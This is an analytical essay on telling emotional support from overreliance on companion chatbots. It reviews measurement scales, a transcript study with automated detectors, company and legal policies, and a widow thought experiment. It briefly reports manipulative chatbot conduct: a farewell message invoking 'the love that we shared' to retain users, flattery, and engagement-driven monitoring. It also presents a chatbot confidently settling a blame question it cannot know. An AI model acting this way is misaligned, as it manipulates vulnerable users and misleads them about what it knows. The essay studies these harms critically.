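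The last statement in the list also combines two claims. A widow who feels less alone after a chat and then finds the energy to ring her sister would agree with the first claim and disagree with the second. Her answer can't show which claim she was thinking of, and only the second helps tell support from overreliance.

Yankouskaya and colleagues stress that dependency, as they use the term, does not necessarily mean anything is wrong. It reflects a level of reliance that could become a problem in some circumstances. A high score on the relationship statements is a reason to ask further questions, but it doesn't by itself show that the reliance is a problem.

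The Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory, or HAABI, measures the emotional bond itself. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, interviewed 52 people in China who had emotional relationships with a chatbot, turned what they said into statements, and tested these on 673 Chinese users. The final version has 20 statements in four groups:

| Part of the HAABI | What it covers |
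|---|---|
| Emotional realism | Belief that the emotional connection is genuine |
| Separation anxiety | Distress at losing the chatbot or being cut off from it |
| Emotional investment | Confiding in the chatbot and sharing daily life with it |
| Romantic intimacy | Romantic fantasies and experiences |

Average scores rose from 2.23 out of 5 among people who saw the chatbot as a tool or assistant to 3.59 among those who saw it as a confidant and 4.17 among those who saw it as a friend, partner or relative. This shows that the scale measures something, although people who call a chatbot their partner are likely to agree with statements about romance.

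HAABI scores correlated more strongly with the share of a person's conversations that were emotional (0.44) than with the time they spent each day (0.27). The emotional share accounts for about 19 percent of the variation in scores, and daily time for about 7 percent. So daily minutes are a poor guide to how strong a bond is, let alone to whether it does harm.

Chen and colleagues intend the scale to be neutral, and their results show that it needs to be. People with higher scores reported more separation anxiety, which is one of the scale's four parts, but they also said more often that the chatbot gave their lives meaning and made them optimistic. Those answers may partly reflect a habit of agreeing with statements. The researchers dropped all the statements worded in the opposite direction because answers to them followed a separate pattern, so agreeing with any of the remaining 20 raises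 the score.

*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, suggests judging a person's bond with a chatbot by its flexibility instead of its strength. The bond would be worrying if the person repeatedly couldn't adapt when the chatbot changed or became unavailable, and if this caused lasting distress or disrupted their daily life. The author presents this as a hypothesis for research, not a diagnosis. The criterion usefully allows for ordinary grief, since someone can be very sad about losing a companion and recover within two weeks. Its weakness is that the problem may become visible only after the loss.

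### Exclusivity, judgement and reflection

Exclusivity is about what the chatbot replaces. It seems more relevant than time spent or symptoms, but an exclusive relationship can have innocent causes. One user in the study by Nguyen and colleagues was sad to be confiding in an AI because she felt she had nobody else. If she had no one before she started, the chatbot didn't replace anyone, and taking it away would leave her with less. To apply the test fairly, one has to know whom she used to talk to and why she stopped.

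Loss of judgement is a separate concern, because someone with a full social life can still let a chatbot make her decisions. A participant in the study by Milton and colleagues felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making any decision, and another person had seen a parent ask one when the children should get up and go to bed. Neither habit proves there is a problem, since many parents take bedtimes from a book. The criterion is whether the person could still weigh the advice and reject it, which a transcript rarely shows.

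The reflection test is based on the idea that a person is the best authority on her own life. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet may not want to learn how spreadsheets work, and that is fine. Someone else may rely on a chatbot every evening and wish she didn't. The test treats these two people differently even if they use the chatbot equally often.

But people can misjudge their own habits. A user ashamed of confiding in software may reject a habit that helps her. And a person who has accepted a false belief from a chatbot will probably endorse the conversation where she picked it up, as Claude users seem to have done when they rated such conversations highly. If she reflects with the help of the same chatbot, the test becomes nearly worthless. It works best if she considers the question on a calm day, with the relevant facts, and after hearing from someone who knows her.

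### Fourteen behaviours and thirty-five harms

Nguyen and colleagues have made the most careful attempt to find these signs in real conversations. They distinguish overreliance from relational harm, because researchers who define intense attachment as harmful cannot test whether it causes harm.

They listed the behaviours and the harms separately. For the behaviours, they screened 417 papers, kept 44, and grouped what these described into 14 kinds of message a user might write. For the harms, they drew on 69 papers about damaging relationships, including romances, friendships, therapy and relationships with AI, and identified 35 harms of three kinds. Individual harms, such as distress or a loss of confidence, affect the user. Dyadic harms affect a particular relationship, with the chatbot or with another person. Social harms, such as isolation, affect the user's wider connections.

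The conversations came from adults who used Replika or Character.AI and had donated their chat histories to an earlier study. The researchers removed 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-played stories, leaving 114 transcripts from 110 people. Three to five of the researchers read each transcript and labelled every user message. They then reviewed one another's labels and kept those that a majority supported.

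At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2 percent), and harm appeared in 12 (10.5 percent). Only 9.8 percent of users' messages showed any of the behaviours, and five transcripts contained 61 percent of those messages.

| Behaviour | Times found | Transcripts | Agreement (α) | Best detector (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the chatbot about one's private life | 608 | 35 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
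| Treating it as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Treating its personal advice as credible | 201 | 22 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Depending on it for comfort | 178 | 16 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Deferring to it on feelings or important judgements | 87 | 13 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Distress when it steps out of its role | 42 | 8 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Catching emotions from it | 32 | 9 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Fear or grief about losing it | 27 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
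| Making it part of one's identity | 26 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Hurt after a conflict with it | 24 | 6 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Claiming that only it understands | 16 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Feeling less alone because of it | 7 | 4 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Feeling less need to talk to other people | 5 | 5 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Returning despite attempts to stop | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The agreement column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how far readers agreed before they compared notes:

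α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and guessing gives about 0. The median was 0.73 for the behaviours and 0.78 for the harms, which is respectable for judgements this subtle. But the paper also reports simple percentages of agreement that don't match these figures. For claims that only the chatbot understands, readers agreed 67 percent of the time. With only two possible answers, chance disagreement can't be much above one half, so alpha should be no higher than about 1 − 0.33 ÷ 0.5 = 0.34, but the paper gives 0.71. The two figures must describe different sets of decisions, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

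The transcripts also cover too little time to show overreliance. Only 63 participants' histories had usable dates, and half of those spanned about two and a half hours or less. Records that short can't show nightly use, which may be why the researchers found only one example of a person returning despite attempts to stop.

### Disclosure as a warning sign

Telling the chatbot about one's private life is the most common behaviour on the list, accounting for over a third of all labels. The paper's example is a user who writes that her parents have been fighting and that it has been hard on her. Anyone who wants comfort has to say something like this. A widow who mentions her husband's death would show this behaviour from her first message, and so would a patient who tells a human therapist why he came.

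Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure, trust and companionship aren't harmful in themselves, and they call the 14 behaviours "relevant to" overreliance rather than proof of it. But the 63.2 percent figure gives equal weight to disclosure, treating the chatbot as a companion, and being unable to stop. Treating the chatbot as a companion appeared in 58 of the 72 transcripts, and companionship is what these apps are for.

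A narrower count would include only the four behaviours that are direct signs of compulsive or exclusive reliance or of lost judgement: returning despite attempts to stop, claiming that only the chatbot understands, feeling less need for other people, and deferring to the chatbot. These appeared in 1, 5, 5 and 13 transcripts respectively. Depending on how much they overlapped, between 13 and 24 of the 114 transcripts (11 to 21 percent) contained at least one, well below 63 percent.

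The link with harm also appears to differ between behaviours. The next table shows the number of times each behaviour coincided with a harm, divided by the number of times the behaviour appeared. The last column excludes the harm "dependency" because it is close to being a behaviour itself.

| Behaviour | Times found | Coincided with a harm | Per 100 | Per 100, without "dependency" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
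| Telling it about private life | 608 | 26 | 4 | 3 |
| Treating it as a companion | 457 | 27 | 6 | 5 |
| Treating its advice as credible | 201 | 21 | 10 | 5 |
| Depending on it for comfort | 178 | 25 | 14 | 8 |
| Deferring to it | 87 | 20 | 23 | 16 |

Deference coincided with harm about five times as often as disclosure did. All the harms come from 12 people, and one message can show several at once, so the exact ratios mean little. Disclosure still appears to be the weakest sign of the five. Even its small link with harm may not be real, because the researchers could record a harm only if the user wrote about it. Someone who told a chatbot nothing about her life would appear unharmed even if she had been harmed.

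There is still a case for keeping disclosure on the list. People usually grow close by confiding, so a sharp increase in disclosure over several weeks might be an early sign of the other behaviours. Measuring that increase would require longer records than these.

A similar objection applies to some of the harms. The category "negative emotions" includes any guilt, sadness or frustration that arises in the conversation. One woman felt bad after a chatbot helped her see that she shouldn't have mocked her boyfriend's interests. Another found comfort in talking and only then realised how lonely she had been. Those discoveries may have been useful, and a chatbot that flattered both women would have served them worse, yet it would have been counted as causing fewer harms.

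Other cases are clearly serious. One woman wrote that she was beginning to hate herself just after the chatbot told her she should see a therapist, which she couldn't afford. Another user credited her companion chatbot with keeping her alive and felt guilty for not spending more time with it. A third told her chatbot that if her relationship ended badly, "I'll hold you responsible", although nobody can hold a chatbot responsible.

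### Finding the behaviours automatically

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could apply the labels. They used three models that run on the researchers' own computers, which kept the conversations private, and built a separate detector for each behaviour. They scored the detectors with a standard measure:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged messages that really show the behaviour, and recall is the share of real examples that the detector finds. F1 combines the two into one score. The researchers set 0.70 as a satisfactory F1 and also required accuracy on messages both with and without the behaviour. Twelve of the 14 detectors met this standard in at least one version.

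No version found any examples of someone feeling less need to talk to other people, or of someone returning despite attempts to stop. These two failures matter because those behaviours are among the clearest signs of exclusive and compulsive use. They were also the rarest behaviours in the data, so the models had very few examples to find, and better records might change the result.

The successes should be discounted somewhat. For each behaviour, the researchers tried 24 combinations of model, instructions and settings and reported the best, which favours lucky results. The examples of several behaviours came from only a few people. And one in five test messages showed the behaviour, far more than in ordinary conversation. When the best detector for treating a chatbot as a companion flagged a message, it was right about 63 percent of the time. Such messages actually occurred at a rate of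 3.6 percent. At that frequency, about 20 percent of its flags would be right if its error rates stayed the same. It might do better, because half of the test messages that didn't show the behaviour were deliberately difficult.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend mild responses to repeated patterns. If a user keeps deferring to a chatbot, for example, it might ask what she thinks before giving its opinion. Stronger measures, such as cutting off access or contacting someone else, would need much better evidence than a detector can supply. They also recognise that a company can spot these patterns only by monitoring people's most intimate conversations, and that it could use the same information to keep users hooked.

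### How companies and lawmakers draw the line

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which the company uses to train the model, comes closest to the reflection test. It accepts forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Under the constitution, if someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give that support and show that it cares about the person having other support in their life. Claude has to estimate what the person would endorse, often from a single conversation and from their account alone. The constitution sets no limit on how much the person may use Claude.

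OpenAI's rule is closer to the exclusivity criterion. Under an October 2025 update to its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, models should support people's ties to the wider world and avoid language that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance (OpenAI's term for something close to overreliance). The same month, the company reported that an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97 percent of a set of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50 percent for the previous version. It also promised to include such tests in its standard checks on future models. The result shows that the model follows OpenAI's rule more often, but not whether the rule is the right one, because software graded the replies against the company's own standards.

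California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, mostly doesn't address how to tell support from overreliance. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Their operators must make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind the minor to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue. None of these duties requires a company to find out whether an adult has become overreliant. Only the break reminder concerns the amount of use, and it is based on session length, which did not distinguish the groups in the study by Milton and colleagues.

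China's internet regulator went much further in the draft rules on human-like AI services that it published for comment in December 2025. The draft would have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It also told providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, to step in when they found extreme emotions or addiction, and not to make replacing social interaction or inducing dependence a design goal. These provisions combine three of the tests (amount of use, addiction and exclusivity), but researchers can't yet reliably make the assessment they call for. Providers would also have to monitor every user's emotions.

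Other legislatures are still choosing an approach. Virginia's General Assembly sent two chatbot bills for study in 2026, one of them about companion chatbots and minors. The resulting *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), from the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), sets out options that focus on a product's design features rather than the content of its replies, and favours settings that protect privacy by default. A practical advantage of regulating design is that legislators can forbid a message telling departing users they will lose "the love that we shared" without having to decide which users are too attached to the chatbot.

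### One widow in three versions

The tests give conflicting results for the same person. Suppose the widow waited forty minutes before calling an ambulance for her husband and has told nobody.

In one version of her story, she spends five hours on a Sunday using a chatbot to work out how to tell her sister. She writes three drafts, rejects most of its suggestions, and goes to see her sister on Monday.

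In another, she writes to the chatbot for twenty minutes every night for four months. She makes her own decisions and sleeps better, but she now sees her friends about once a month instead of every week. She gets uneasy when the app is down.

In the last case, she sees her sister every day and seldom uses a chatbot. One evening she tells it about the forty minutes and asks whether she is to blame for the death. The chatbot tells her she isn't. She believes it, feels enormous relief and never raises the subject with anyone else.

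| Test | Prepares a talk with her sister | Writes every night, sees friends less | Lets the chatbot decide whether she is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | Worrying: five hours in a day | Short sessions, but frequent | Not worrying: ten minutes, once |
| Addiction-style symptoms | None | Some unease, no failed attempt to stop | None |
| Exclusivity | None | Worrying if the chatbot took her friends' place | None |
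| Loss of judgement | None | None | Worrying |
| Endorsement on reflection | Yes | Uncertain | Probably, at least at first |

Ranking the three versions by amount of use gives almost the opposite order to ranking them by loss of judgement. A two-hour reminder would interrupt the widow only in the Sunday version, when the chatbot is helping her reach another person. The list of 14 behaviours would flag all three versions, because she tells the chatbot about her private life in each.

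The nightly version is the hardest to judge because the facts given so far don't settle it. Her friends may have stopped inviting her, as sometimes happens to widows whose friends are mostly couples, and the chatbot may be filling evenings that were already empty. Or she may be turning down invitations because it is easier to stay in and write. A detector reading her messages could not tell which was happening unless she mentioned it, but a friend could ask her. She could also try a week without the chatbot and see whether she manages and whom she calls, which would test for both flexibility and exclusivity. If she missed her friends and still couldn't bring herself to see them, that would count as overreliance by most of the tests.

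Most of the tests miss the version about blame. She isn't addicted or isolated, and deferring to the chatbot for one evening doesn't amount to emotional overreliance. She would also pass the reflection test while her relief lasted. But the chatbot could not answer either part of her question well, because it has only the few sentences she typed. Whether her husband would have lived if she had called sooner is a medical question that depends on his records, and whether it was reasonable to wait depends on what she saw and knew that night.

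The verdict may well be correct, since many people in her position have done nothing wrong. But if the chatbot had told her that the delay cost him his life, she would have had no more reason to doubt it, and she might have believed it for years. It could instead have said that it couldn't know, explained what his doctor would be able to tell her, and asked what she had noticed during those forty minutes. She would have felt less relieved that night, but she would have had a reason to call his doctor in the morning.
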